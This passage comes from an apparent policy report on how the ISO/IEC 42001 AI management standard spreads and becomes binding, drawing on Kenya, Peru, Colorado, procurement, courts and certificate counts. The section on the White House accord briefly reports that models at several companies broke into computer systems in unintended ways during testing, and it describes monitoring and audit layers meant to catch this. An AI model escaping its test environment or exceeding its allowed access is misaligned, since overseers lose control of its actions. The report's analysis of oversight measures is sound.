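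Product Compliance Institute's *Kenya* gives 30 September 2024 as the proposed date of adoption and describes the code as already published, although it still had its draft number. The gazette's declaration of October 2025, more than a year later, did not include KS 3007. Digital Policy Alert's timeline stops at the close of the consultation in June 2024, and CMS still describes the code as unfinished. The reason for the delay is unclear. Meanwhile, Kenya's national AI strategy, as EY (2025) summarises it, lists the draft code among the things the country relies on in place of a dedicated AI law.

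### Kenya's two bills

Kenya's attempts to pass an AI law have gone no better. The Robotics Society of Kenya drafted an AI bill in 2023, but according to CMS it has not advanced in parliament. A more serious attempt came in February 2026, when Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill was published.

The Bill would have created something close to the regulator described earlier. According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), an independent AI Commissioner could inspect premises, systems and records, demand information from AI providers, summon witnesses and impose fines. Providers and users of high-risk systems would have to assess risks and effects on human rights before deployment. Anyone who skipped the risk assessment could face a fine of up to five million shillings (nearly $40,000), two years in prison, or both. The Commissioner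 would also investigate complaints and keep a public register of high-risk systems. Firms would also have to keep records on these systems for at least five years and report annually on their compliance, according to EY's *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026).

One of the Bill's stated aims was to align Kenya with international AI standards. The Commissioner would have written codes of practice and standards as well as enforced the law. The Commissioner could therefore have started with KS ISO/IEC 42001, added the tests it leaves out, and sent inspectors to check whether firms ran them.

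The Bill had its first reading on 2 April and then reached the second reading stage, according to Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026). In October the Senate's technology committee rejected it. Ngugi's *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (2026) reports that the committee thought heavy fines, criminal liability and constant compliance duties would drive local developers out of a young market. Ngugi has some sympathy with this, since most Kenyan AI firms are start-ups with thin margins that adapt open-source tools, but points out that rejecting the Bill leaves the original problem unsolved. On 4 December, Whitehead's *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (2026) reported that the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the Bill and wait for a national AI policy before legislating.

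The committee's reasons concern cost and timing. They are not evidence that a ready-made standard makes legislators less willing to pass a law, but they don't rule it out. Meanwhile, existing authorities have done what they can within their powers. In July 2026 Kenya's data protection authority, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, issued its *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

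Kenya had a national version of ISO/IEC 42001 within months, while its own code has been a draft for more than two years and neither bill has become law. Reprinting an international text required no agreement among Kenyans about what AI firms should have to do, whereas the code required some and the Bill, with its prison terms, required a great deal. Even a reprint can be slow, however, and Slovenia took nearly 22 months to produce its first edition.

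### Who wrote the text

Countries that adopt ISO/IEC 42001 are adopting the work of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC's joint committee on information technology. Experts from more than 50 countries took part, according to Standards Australia. That is a broad group for international rule-making, but most of ISO's 173 members probably had nobody involved.

The number of participating countries is also a weak measure of influence, because a delegation that sent one person to one meeting counts the same as one that supplied an editor and a dozen specialists for years. Taking part is expensive, so large technology companies and rich countries probably supply most of the sustained work. Critics of international standard-setting have long complained about this, and add that consumer groups, unions and human rights organisations can rarely afford to keep an expert on a technical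 committee. It matters a good deal whether the people affected were represented, because the standard lets each organisation decide which risks to them are acceptable.

ISO's leaders accept at least part of the criticism. At the organisation's 2025 annual meeting in Kigali, its president, Sung Hwan Cho, called for everyone, especially people from developing countries, to help shape the future of AI. By ISO's account, the meeting drew 150 delegations and more than 1,000 participants. Holding it in Rwanda was a real gesture, and attendees may go on to join committees. But attending does not itself give anyone a vote on a standard's wording or fund the years of work between drafts.

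Standards bodies can also answer that ISO/IEC 42001 imposes no foreign values, because it leaves the important choices open. Serwano argues along these lines that AI management standards can accommodate diverse principles and values. The text does leave those choices open, so Kenya's lenders would not be applying a threshold picked in California or Beijing. But each firm, not Kenya as a country, would make those choices, and it was the international committee that decided to leave them open.

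National adoption does little to correct this. The public enquiry comes after the international text is complete, and a country that wants an identical version can only accept or refuse it. Someone in Nairobi who thinks lenders should publish their impact assessments could say so in the enquiry, but the bureau could not add that requirement and still call the result identical to ISO/IEC 42001. Under their rules, the 34 European bodies could not even refuse the text once CEN had approved it.

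### What a national number changes

Further adoptions seem likely. Adoption is cheap, trade rules favour it, standards bodies can sell the national version, and a government can announce it without a fight in parliament. Kenya adopted the standard without an AI law, and European countries that have such a law adopted it too. Adoption is therefore poor evidence of how seriously a government takes the risks of AI.

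Adoption puts the standard in the local catalogue, where firms and officials are more likely to find it, and gives ministries a national document to cite in a tender or a decree. Local drafters can also draw on the adopted text, as they did for Kenya's code.

The World Trade Organization's agreement defines a standard as a document "with which compliance is not mandatory", and adopting one as a national standard doesn't change that. Kenya's gazette notices declare that the listed texts are Kenya Standards from the date of publication, but they don't name anyone who must follow them, set a deadline for compliance or provide a penalty. A lender in Nairobi breaks no rule by ignoring KS ISO/IEC 42001, and the standard's publication gives no official the right to examine the lender's model. For that to change, someone has to attach a consequence to the standard, as Peru did by placing an obligation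 on public bodies, or as Colorado did by writing a safe harbour into its AI law.

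## How a voluntary standard becomes binding

Ministers, legislators, licensing authorities, public buyers and judges can all penalize a firm for ignoring a standard. Pressure from private customers and foreign markets can have the same effect without government help. These pressures apply to different firms, and some involve much more checking of compliance than others.

### Peru writes the standard into a decree

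The most direct route is incorporation by reference, in which a law or decree makes a standard binding by naming it. Peru's government took this route in the regulations for its AI law, the *Decreto Supremo que aprueba el Reglamento de la Ley Nº 31814* (2025), which the prime minister's office (Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros) published in September 2025. Article 28.2 requires public bodies to use NTP-ISO/IEC 42001:2025, the Peruvian edition of the standard, when they develop AI systems. That one sentence makes the whole standard binding on them, although the decree neither reprints nor summarises it.

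Article 28.2 covers public bodies that develop AI systems, but it doesn't clearly cover those that only implement them. Under the decree, developers design, program or train a system, while implementers integrate or deploy one. A ministry that trains its own model to sort benefit applications is a developer, but a public hospital that buys a finished diagnostic tool is probably only an implementer. Public bodies also have to "use" the standard but don't have to obtain a certificate, so the ministry's management system doesn't need an outside audit. Article 29 does require regular digital security audits, before a system goes live and while it operates, but it doesn't specify who carries them out.

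Congress, the courts, the ministries and the constitutionally autonomous bodies had until September 2026 to comply. Regional governments, public universities, state companies and the public health insurer have until September 2027, and three of the seven categories of municipality have until September 2028. The duties are optional for the other four categories, depending on their resources and capacity.

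The decree only encourages private firms to use the standard, which article 33 lists among several technical standards that the government will promote. Firms do have some duties. Assessing creditworthiness counts as high-risk in Peru, so a lender like the hypothetical one above would have to keep an up-to-date record of how its model works, where the data came from and what social effects it expects. It would also need trained staff who can overrule the model. Public bodies must carry out an impact assessment before they develop or deploy a high-risk system, but for private firms the assessment is voluntary. The lender could skip both ISO/IEC 42001 and the assessment without breaching the decree. A woman it wrongly refused could still argue that it had breached article 27, which requires developers and implementers to avoid discriminatory results.

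The Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation, part of the prime minister's office, supervises compliance with the decree. It can ask for information, send recommendations and technical alerts, and take reports from the public online. If a public body fails to implement the rules, the secretariat reports the officials responsible to the Comptroller General, who audits the Peruvian state. If it learns of a suspected violation of data protection or other fundamental rights, by a firm or a public body, it passes the case to the relevant authority. People who believe an AI system has harmed them can also complain directly to the consumer protection agency or the data protection authority. The decree sets no fines of its own and gives the secretariat no express power to enter premises.

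Reporting an official to the Comptroller may well work better than fining a ministry, since a fine would only move public money from one account to another. But a breach is hard to prove because ISO/IEC 42001 leaves scope, risk criteria and most controls to the organisation. A ministry with little documentation can therefore claim, with some justification, that it "uses" the standard. Peru's rule would be easier to enforce if it also required a certificate, or at least a published statement of applicability.

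Another weakness is that Article 2 of the decree requires public bodies to pay for compliance out of their existing budgets. A large ministry can probably absorb the cost of the extra staff, assessments and internal audits, but a regional government with one computer specialist probably can't. Its cheapest way to comply is to stop developing AI or to buy finished products, which may fall outside Article 28.2.

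### The order of 2007

Peru had made international standards compulsory before. In 2007, the prime minister's office required the state to use NTP-ISO/IEC 17799, the national edition of an international code of practice for information security. ISO renumbered the international text as 27002 the same year, but Peru's order kept the old number. Resolutions in 2012 and 2016 made successive national editions of ISO/IEC 27001, the certifiable standard, compulsory for public bodies. The 2025 decree repealed the 2007 order and replaced it with a duty to use the current versions of NTP-ISO/IEC 27002 and of NTP-ISO 31000, on risk management.

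So the repeal updated the old duty rather than abandoning it. It is much less clear whether that duty had made the Peruvian state more secure. The decree's preamble covers the legal basis for the new rules and the consultations behind them, but not how many bodies had followed the old order in its 18 years or what was learned from their experience. Renewing the mandate suggests that officials still liked the idea, but not that anyone had complied. Better information may eventually be available for AI, because the secretariat must report to a congressional committee every March on progress with AI services and policy, and it could include the number of bodies with a working management system.

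Every country that uses this method has to choose between citing a fixed edition of a standard and citing whichever edition is current. Article 28.2 names the 2025 edition of the AI standard, so it could one day refer to an outdated text, as the order of 2007 did. The decree's rule on information security refers to the current edition. That keeps the duty up to date, but it also lets an international committee, followed by Peru's standards body, change what the law requires without the approval of any Peruvian minister. This matters more for a standard on which risks to citizens an organisation may accept than for one on screw threads.

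Another objection is that people should be able to read the rules that bind the state, but the full text of ISO/IEC 42001 costs money. In a 2024 case about toy safety standards, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. A Peruvian who wants to know what article 28.2 requires of a ministry has an equally good argument, but the EU ruling does not bind Peruvian courts.

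### Colorado offers a defence, then withdraws it

A safe harbour gives firms a reason to follow a standard without requiring them to. The legislature imposes a duty, makes firms liable for breaching it, and protects those that follow a named standard. Colorado included a safe harbour in its 2024 AI Act, which aimed to prevent discrimination by AI in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and loans. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Law* explains that the Act offered firms rebuttable presumptions, which the state's attorney general could try to overturn, and an affirmative defence, which the firm had to establish.

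According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk management, a firm using the defence had to have found and cured its violation through feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review. It also had to comply with both the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and ISO/IEC 42001, with another recognised framework at least as demanding as the Act, or with one that the attorney general had designated.

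A certificate alone would therefore have protected nobody. Suppose the hypothetical London company's software for ranking job applicants placed older people lower on the list, and a Colorado employer used it. The standard could have helped the company establish a defence if it had discovered the problem through its own testing and fixed it. If it had held a certificate for years but never compared applicants by age, it would have had no defence, even with well-kept records. ISO/IEC 42001 does not itself require firms to look for discrimination in any particular way, but Colorado rewarded them for finding and fixing it, an approach other countries could copy.

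Colorado never tried it. Companies complained that the Act was too complex, xAI sued to stop it, and the attorney general agreed not to enforce it while the court considered the case. The legislature had already postponed the start from February to June 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* reports that the new law was due to start on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's challenge delayed it.

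Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* lists what the legislature removed. Firms no longer have an explicit duty of care, and they need not tell the attorney general about discrimination they discover. Those that use AI for important decisions no longer have to run a risk management programme or carry out impact assessments. The legislature also removed the affirmative defences. In their place, a firm normally gets 60 days to cure a violation after the attorney general notifies it, whether or not it follows any standard. The attorney general can skip this step if the firm broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

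People assessed using the software may not be worse off. Under the new law, a firm must tell them when an automated system materially influences a decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the firm must explain within 30 days what part the system played. They can ask to correct inaccurate personal data and to have a human reconsider the decision, to the extent commercially reasonable. These rights don't depend on how well the firm manages its AI internally, and a rejected applicant would probably find them more useful than the firm's certificate. But only the attorney general can enforce the law, so the applicant cannot sue under it.

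Goodwin expects many firms to keep using AI governance frameworks anyway. The new law divides liability for discrimination between a system's developer and its user according to fault, and voids contracts that shift that liability, so both have a reason to keep evidence that they took care. This prediction is plausible, but Goodwin advises companies on these matters, and nobody has experience with the new law yet.

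Safe harbours have lasted longer elsewhere. Ohio has offered one since 2018 to companies sued after a data breach, and the ISO/IEC 27000 family is among the eligible standards. Texas's 2025 AI act gives a defence to firms that substantially comply with NIST's guidance for generative AI or another recognised framework, but it doesn't name ISO/IEC 42001. India's 2011 rules on sensitive personal data named IS/ISO/IEC 27001, the Indian edition of ISO/IEC 27001. A company that followed it counted as having reasonable security practices if a government-approved auditor checked its practices at least once a year.

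India's rules gave companies a reason to follow the standard because a company that was careless with the data the rules covered could owe compensation. A safe harbour is useful only to a firm that has a legal duty, since a firm that nobody can sue or fine doesn't need a defence. A country with no AI law would therefore have to attach a clause like Colorado's to an existing liability, for example under consumer credit or data protection law.

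### Licence conditions

Some authorities can require firms to meet a standard because they already license or supervise those firms for reasons unrelated to AI. Germany did this for information security. In 2015 its Federal Network Agency, which supervises energy networks, required electricity and gas network operators to obtain an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate by 31 January 2018. Accredited certification bodies carried out the audits, and the agency could order an operator that fell short to comply.

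Germany's rule also made up partly for the vagueness of a general standard. The agency's catalogue of requirements covered the systems needed for safe network operation, so an operator couldn't certify only its billing department and leave out the control room. It also told operators to take account of a further standard written for the energy industry. A regulator that knows a sector can make decisions that an international standard leaves open, without having to write a new standard.

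A central bank could treat lenders similarly. Kenya has no AI regulator, but under regulations from 2022 its central bank licenses digital credit providers, the companies that lend by phone. If its legal powers allowed it, the bank could require each licensed lender to follow KS ISO/IEC 42001, include its scoring model in the scope and compare how often it wrongly refuses men and women. A lender that refused to comply could lose its licence. This would make the hypothetical lender much more likely to follow the standard than national adoption does, because its whole business would be at risk.

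The cost would fall hardest on small lenders. A central bank may also have nobody able to judge whether a lender's comparison of refusals is sound, and would then rely on the certification body that the lender pays. The method also covers only sectors that already have a licensing authority. In many countries nobody licenses software for ranking job applicants, so officials have no licence to attach a condition to.

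### Public purchasing

A government can make a standard binding on its suppliers by buying only from those that meet it, and it usually needs no new law to do so. Since October 2014, for example, British central government has asked bidders for certain contracts, including many that involve personal information, to show that they meet Cyber Essentials, a national scheme of basic security controls. The Cabinet Office introduced this through a purchasing policy note, without an act of Parliament. The buyer checks the evidence, and a bidder that cannot provide any may lose the contract.

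Public purchasing rules limit a buyer's power to insist on a certificate. Under Article 62 of the EU's 2014 procurement directive, a public buyer may ask for certificates of compliance with quality assurance standards, but it must recognise equivalent certificates from other member states. It must also accept other evidence if a bidder could not get a certificate in time through no fault of its own and proves that its measures meet the standard. These rules protect small and foreign firms from tenders written around a competitor's certificate. A certificate is therefore often the most convenient proof for a bidder, but not strictly the only one.

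Certification companies and consultants have an interest in saying that governments already demand ISO/IEC 42001, so their claims are weak evidence. A published tender or purchasing rule would be much stronger evidence. Peru's decree may lead to such tenders because it requires public bodies to use the standard when they develop AI. A ministry that hires a software firm to build a system would presumably have to pass some of that duty on in the contract. The ministry could write the tender to require a certificate or only a set of documents.

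A public buyer can also go beyond asking for a certificate and write into the contract whatever the standard leaves to the supplier. A health ministry buying a diagnostic tool could set a maximum rate of missed cancers and require separate results for men and women, the right to run its own tests, and a refund if the tool fails. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 would still be useful evidence that the supplier can keep records and respond to problems. The ministry would need some expertise to choose the performance threshold in the contract.

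Government purchasing rules don't affect a firm that never sells to the state. The phone lender's customers are market traders and salaried workers, so it could ignore every government tender without losing business. But where the state is the largest buyer of software, a purchasing rule may reach many of the firms that matter, and the government can apply it to the next contract without waiting for parliament to pass a law.

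### Standards in court

A court can use a standard as evidence against a firm even if no law mentions the standard and the firm never agreed to follow it. In a negligence case, the judge or jury must decide whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published standard is a convenient record of what informed people thought sensible at the time. In *Ward v The Ritz Hotel* (1992), an English case about a fall over a low balcony balustrade, the Court of Appeal treated the height recommended in a British Standard as strong evidence of what safety required, although the standard was not legally binding and the hotel had never promised to follow it.

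Complying with a standard doesn't guarantee a defence. The classic American authority is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which a storm sank two coal barges and the tugs towing them had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, so the owner could claim to have followed the custom of the trade, but the court still found the tugs unseaworthy. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag in adopting available precautions and that "courts must in the end say what is required". On the same reasoning, an AI firm that did what every certified firm does could lose if a cheap and obvious test would have exposed the fault.

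National adoption may make some difference to whether a court relies on a standard. In *Wilson v Best Travel* (1993), an English tourist fell through a glass door at a Greek hotel and sued the tour operator. The glass met Greek safety standards but not British ones, and the court held that the operator had not been negligent in offering the hotel. A judge in Nairobi looking for a local measure of good AI management could use KS ISO/IEC 42001, the Kenyan edition of the international standard. Without a national edition, the defendant could argue that nobody in Kenya was expected to follow the international one, though the judge might reasonably reject that argument.

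ISO/IEC 42001 would help a court less than the standard for balustrades did. A court can check whether a balustrade is high enough, but a judge hearing a patient's claim over a diagnostic tool that missed her tumour would find no acceptable rate of missed tumours in ISO/IEC 42001. The standard does list things that a careful firm would have done, such as considering foreseeable misuse and monitoring the tool after release, and a firm that did none of them would look careless.

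The firm's records may matter more in court. Where the rules of procedure let the patient's lawyers obtain them, an impact assessment could show that managers knew the tool performed badly on younger women and formally accepted the risk. A firm that writes honest assessments therefore creates evidence against itself. This helps injured patients, but it also gives the firm's lawyers a reason to prefer vague assessments. Colorado's defence for firms that found and corrected their own violations would have reduced that incentive.

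Litigation comes after the harm, is expensive and depends on someone discovering what went wrong. It also suits some harms much better than others. Negligence law readily covers the patient's physical injury. But a trader whom the lender wrongly refused has lost only money or an opportunity, and common-law courts are reluctant to award damages for that in negligence. She would usually do better under discrimination or data protection law, if her country has any that applies. She also has to know that the refusal was wrong, which even the lender may not know.

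### The White House accord

Governments can also ask companies for voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control over the most advanced models. The companies are to monitor the models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check it too, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all three.

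The accord, as quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), does not mention ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework or any other outside standard. The companies agreed to meet regularly and work out safety standards among themselves. In December the White House announced the first deadlines, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company is to hire its auditor by 31 December 2026 and have "minimum internal standards" for its controls by 31 January 2027. Each company writes these standards itself, and the auditor will presumably check the company against them.

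Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. The accord also doesn't specify who may be an auditor, as Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO*. She argues that two companies could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour, for instance if one evaluator had helped design the controls it was checking, or had agreed to leave the main risks out of scope. Desai runs an audit firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules on who may audit would probably bring her business, but she is right that the accord contains no such rules.

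The accord is fairly specific about dangers, mentioning cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems in unintended ways, which had happened in testing at several of the companies. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require every firm to test for these dangers, but it has a published text and a system for accrediting auditors, which the accord lacks. A signatory might be tempted to present an ISO/IEC 42001 audit as its outside assessment, especially as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already hold certificates. Such an audit could check whether the company follows its own procedures for monitoring models, but it would not by itself reveal whether a model can break out of a test environment.

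Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord sets no penalty for a company that misses a deadline or ignores its auditor. The main consequence would be embarrassment before a president whose goodwill is valuable to all six companies, which may be considerable while he remains interested. The signatories also accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law.

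A company's public promise can acquire some legal force through consumer protection law. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has brought cases against firms that falsely claimed to take part in Privacy Shield, a voluntary scheme for protecting Europeans' data. A company might face a similar case if it announced an outside audit and never commissioned one, or advertised a certificate it didn't hold. Many countries without an AI regulator have consumer protection laws that forbid false advertising. These laws can hold a firm to its claims, but they don't affect firms that make none.

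### Which routes need a statute

Purchasing rules and licence conditions are the most promising ways to make a standard binding when a government cannot get an AI law through parliament, because it may already have the powers it needs. Licence conditions can also reach firms that do not want to be regulated. In the table, "statute" means any law passed by a legislature, whether or not it concerns AI.

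| Route | Who is bound | Who checks | What follows a breach | Does it need a statute? | Does it reach firms that never volunteered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decree naming the standard (Peru) | Public bodies that develop AI | The government's digital secretariat | A report on the officials to the Comptroller General | Yes, as the basis for the decree | Not in Peru, but a decree could name private firms |
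| Safe harbour (Colorado's 2024 Act) | Nobody; firms choose whether to seek protection | The attorney general | The firm loses its defence | Yes, to create both the liability and the defence | No |
| Licence condition or sector rule (German energy networks) | Every firm the rule covers | Certification bodies and the sector's regulator | An order to comply, or loss of a licence where there is one | Yes, but an existing sector law may be enough | Yes, within the sector |
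| Public purchasing | Firms that want government contracts | The public buyer | Loss of the bid or the contract | Usually no new one | No |
| Negligence cases | Anyone who owes a duty of care | A court, after the harm | Damages | Not in common-law countries | Yes |
| Government accord (United States) | The companies that sign | Auditors the companies hire | No stated penalty | No | No |

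## How certificates spread: ISO 9001, ISO/IEC 27001 and now AI

Most certified firms seem to have sought certification because a customer wanted it, rather than because a law required it. Customer demand has been enough to spread the older standards very widely. At the end of 2025, organisations held 1,611,729 valid certificates for quality management (ISO 9001), according to Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026). A year earlier they held 96,709 for information security (ISO/IEC 27001). There are probably several hundred for AI management (ISO/IEC 42001). For a country without an AI regulator, the important question is which firms would adopt the standard as it spreads, since it does nothing about firms that never adopt it.

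### Counting certificates

The main source is the ISO Survey, an annual count of valid certificates from accredited certification bodies. Harmes-Liedtke's *QI Data* (2020) explains that the oil company Mobil started the survey in 1990 and ISO took it over in 1996. ISO used to send certification bodies a voluntary questionnaire. In 2019, important certification bodies in Japan, South Korea, Britain, the United States and other countries didn't take part. ISO didn't publish a list of respondents, so when a country's total fell, readers couldn't tell whether firms had dropped their certificates or a large certification body hadn't replied.

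| Date | ISO 9001 | ISO/IEC 27001 |
|---|---|---|
| January 1993 | about 28,000 | Not yet published |
| End of 2006 | about 897,000 | about 5,800 |
| End of 2016 | 1,106,356 | 33,290 |
| End of 2018 | 878,664 | 31,910 |
| End of 2020 | 916,842 | 44,499 |
| End of 2022 | about 1,265,000 | about 71,500 |
| End of 2023 | 837,978 | 47,291 |
| End of 2024 | 1,474,118 | 96,709 |

The 2016 figures are from ISO (2017). The 2018 and 2020 figures are from the Chartered Quality Institute's summary, *2020 ISO Survey of Management System Standards reveals 17% increase in certifications*, and the 2023 and 2024 figures are from Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025). The rest are from ISO's survey for each year.

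The table is misleading in two places if read straight down. Until 2018, ISO asked certification bodies for the number of certified sites, but some reported the number of certificates instead. A company with one certificate for ten factories could therefore count as one or as ten. ISO then began asking for the two numbers separately, which probably explains much of the apparent fall in the ISO 9001 figures between 2016 and 2018.

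The second break is much larger. ISO 9001 appears to lose over 400,000 certificates in 2023 and gain 636,140 in 2024, but the real number can't have changed that much. The most likely explanation is that most Chinese certificates were missing from the 2023 count. China had 651,851 ISO 9001 certificates in 2024, and without them that year's world total would be 822,267, very close to the 2023 total. The data source also changed. The 2024 figures come from IAF CertSearch, an international database of accredited certificates that held only about half of the world's certificates earlier that year (IAF, 2024).

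Missing Chinese data can explain only part of the rise in ISO/IEC 27001 certificates from 2023 to 2024. The leading country, almost certainly China, held 33,359 certificates in 2024. Without them, the 2024 total is about 63,000, still a third more than the entire count for 2023. Either other certification bodies had also failed to report, or the standard was growing quickly.

The safest comparison skips 2023. Between 2022 and 2024, ISO 9001 grew by about 8% a year and ISO/IEC 27001 by about 16%, though the data source changed during that period. The 2025 survey allows a cleaner comparison for ISO 9001, which grew by 9% in a year. So quality certification is still expanding after more than three decades, and information security certification is smaller but has been growing about twice as fast.

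China's share of all the certificates in the survey rose from 31.7% in 2019, by Harmes-Liedtke's count, to at least 47% in 2024, counting only its certificates for quality, environmental management and workplace safety. In 2024 it had 44% of ISO 9001 certificates and probably 34% of those for ISO/IEC 27001. The United States, which has a larger economy, had 2% and 4%.

China's market regulator counted 1,214 certification bodies in 2025, with revenue of 59 billion yuan (over $8 billion), according to GMT8 Press' *The statistical data on China's certification, accreditation, inspection, and testing* (2026). These figures include product certificates, which the ISO Survey leaves out. Still, because so many of the world's certificates are in China, the global total is a poor guide to what will happen in Kenya or Peru.

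### What made firms seek certificates

*Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices* (2002), by Guler, Guillén and Macpherson, is the best-known study of how ISO 9001 spread across borders. They tracked the number of certificates in 85 countries from 1993 to 1998 and used regressions to identify what was associated with faster adoption. Certificates spread further where the state played a larger role in the economy and where foreign multinationals had a larger presence. They attribute this to the ability of governments and multinationals to compel their suppliers. A ministry or a foreign carmaker, for example, can refuse to buy from a parts manufacturer that isn't certified.

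Firms were also more likely to adopt the standard if their country traded heavily with others that had adopted it. They followed firms in countries with a similar pattern of trade too, which were often their rivals for the same buyers. A Malaysian electronics firm might get certified because its Japanese customer asked, or because its competitors in Thailand could already show that customer a certificate.

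Country totals can't show why a particular firm sought a certificate, and countries with many multinationals differ from those with few in ways that a regression may miss. *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains* (Corbett, 2006) instead uses data on firms to test a popular explanation of how the ISO 9000 family, which includes ISO 9001, spread. According to this explanation, European firms were the first to seek certificates in large numbers and then required them of their suppliers, including those abroad. Once the standard had entered a country this way, firms that sold nothing to Europe are said to have adopted it too.

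Corbett identified four conditions that would all have to hold if supply chains had spread the standard, and tested them on a survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries. The results were consistent with that explanation. He concluded that a firm exporting goods to a country may also be importing that country's management practices. This is good evidence but not proof, because a survey taken afterwards can't rule out every other reason why exporters certified early.

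The last step is the most encouraging for a country without a regulator. If the standard spread from exporters to firms that didn't export, foreign customers' demands could eventually lead much of the domestic economy to adopt a standard. But it may have spread mainly because certified exporters made demands of their own suppliers. A phone lender that borrows from a local bank and lends to market traders isn't in any exporter's supply chain, so it wouldn't face those demands.

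In *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard ISO/IEC 27001*, Mirtsch, Kinne and Blind (2021) looked for adopters by searching the websites of more than 900,000 German firms for mentions of the standard. Only 2,664 firms, or about 0.3%, mentioned it. Larger and more innovative firms were more likely to be certified, and almost half of the certified firms provided information and communications services. The method misses firms that don't advertise their certificates, but a firm that wants to impress customers has good reason to mention its certificate on its website.

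Many of the 2,664 firms were referring to the certificate of a partner, such as the data centre that stored their files, rather than one of their own. The same could easily happen with AI. A start-up that builds a medical chatbot on Amazon's cloud can truthfully advertise that the chatbot runs on a certified AI service, even if no auditor has looked at how the start-up itself deals with bad medical advice.

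### What Peru's certificates suggest about the state

Peru is a useful test of what a government can do to spread certificates, because it has promoted two standards in different ways. One of them, ISO 37001, is for managing bribery risk. In 2024 Peru held 2,359 of the world's 9,952 ISO 37001 certificates, second to Italy, according to Global STD. Peru therefore had 24% of the certificates with less than 0.5% of the world's population.

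Peru probably has so many ISO 37001 certificates because the state rewarded them. Its standard tender documents have given bidders extra points for a certificate, and a company that had a proper programme for preventing bribery can escape liability if an employee pays a bribe. Exports are an unlikely explanation, since most countries that export far more than Peru have far fewer certificates.

Peru supported ISO/IEC 27001 through the orders described earlier, which made the standard compulsory for public bodies. In 2024 the United States had the most certificates for that standard in the Americas, with 4,260, followed by Mexico with 475 and Brazil with 373, so Peru had fewer than 373. Public bodies may have followed the standard faithfully without paying for an audit, which can't be determined from the number of certificates. The number does suggest that governments get certificates by rewarding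 certification, and that an order to "use" a standard produces few of them. Peru's 2025 decree on AI is also an order to use a standard.

### Firms that nobody asks

In these studies, powerful customers drive the spread of certificates. The customer can be a multinational, a foreign importer, a bank or a ministry, but it must be large enough to make demands and care enough about certification to require it. Many firms that use AI on the public have no such customer.

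Consumers are the clearest example of buyers who don't demand certificates. A trader who needs a loan to restock her stall by Saturday will not ask whether the lender has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and if she did, the lender could lend to somebody else. The hypothetical lender described earlier had a foreign investor who wanted a certificate. A rival with local funding would not face that pressure, even if it used the same model and refused the same women.

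Firms that sell only in their own country do not face the pressure that Corbett traced, unless they supply an exporter. In a small economy, this group may include most of the companies that use AI to sort job applicants, set rents or mark exams.

Whether suppliers to the state seek certification depends largely on the tender. Governments were among the strongest forces behind the spread of ISO 9001, and Peru's anti-bribery certificates show how quickly bidders respond to a tender rule. But if a county government buys software to choose which pupils get a bursary and its tender doesn't mention the AI standard, the supplier has no reason to get certified. A police force buying face recognition might even prefer a supplier that keeps fewer records.

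In all these cases, the people whom the AI may harm are not the ones who can ask for a certificate. Employers buy the London company's software for ranking applicants, so the company will get certified if employers want it to, and they may want the audit to reassure them about confidentiality or lawsuits. A law with a regulator would cover everyone, including the local lender and the bursary software. Certification driven by customers will probably cover the firms that sell to cautious customers, and many of those firms already had good reasons to be careful.

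Cost keeps some companies from getting certified. CEPA expects large companies to be able to afford to hold certificates to both ISO/IEC 42001 and the new European standard, while small vendors may struggle to pay the consultants and auditors.

### Who holds ISO/IEC 42001

The ISO Survey for 2025, published in autumn 2026, is the first edition to count certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. Global ACI's summary of the results gives totals for quality, environmental management and workplace safety, but not for AI.

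The numbers in circulation come from companies with something to sell. NovelVista, a training firm, cites industry compilations that put the total at about 350 certified organisations by mid-2026. In an October press release, published by LiveNews.co.nz as *Among the Giants* (2026), the Malaysian technology company Aventra said it had joined "fewer than 400 organizations worldwide" and was one of fewer than ten holders in Malaysia. A newly certified company has an interest in making its certificate seem rare.

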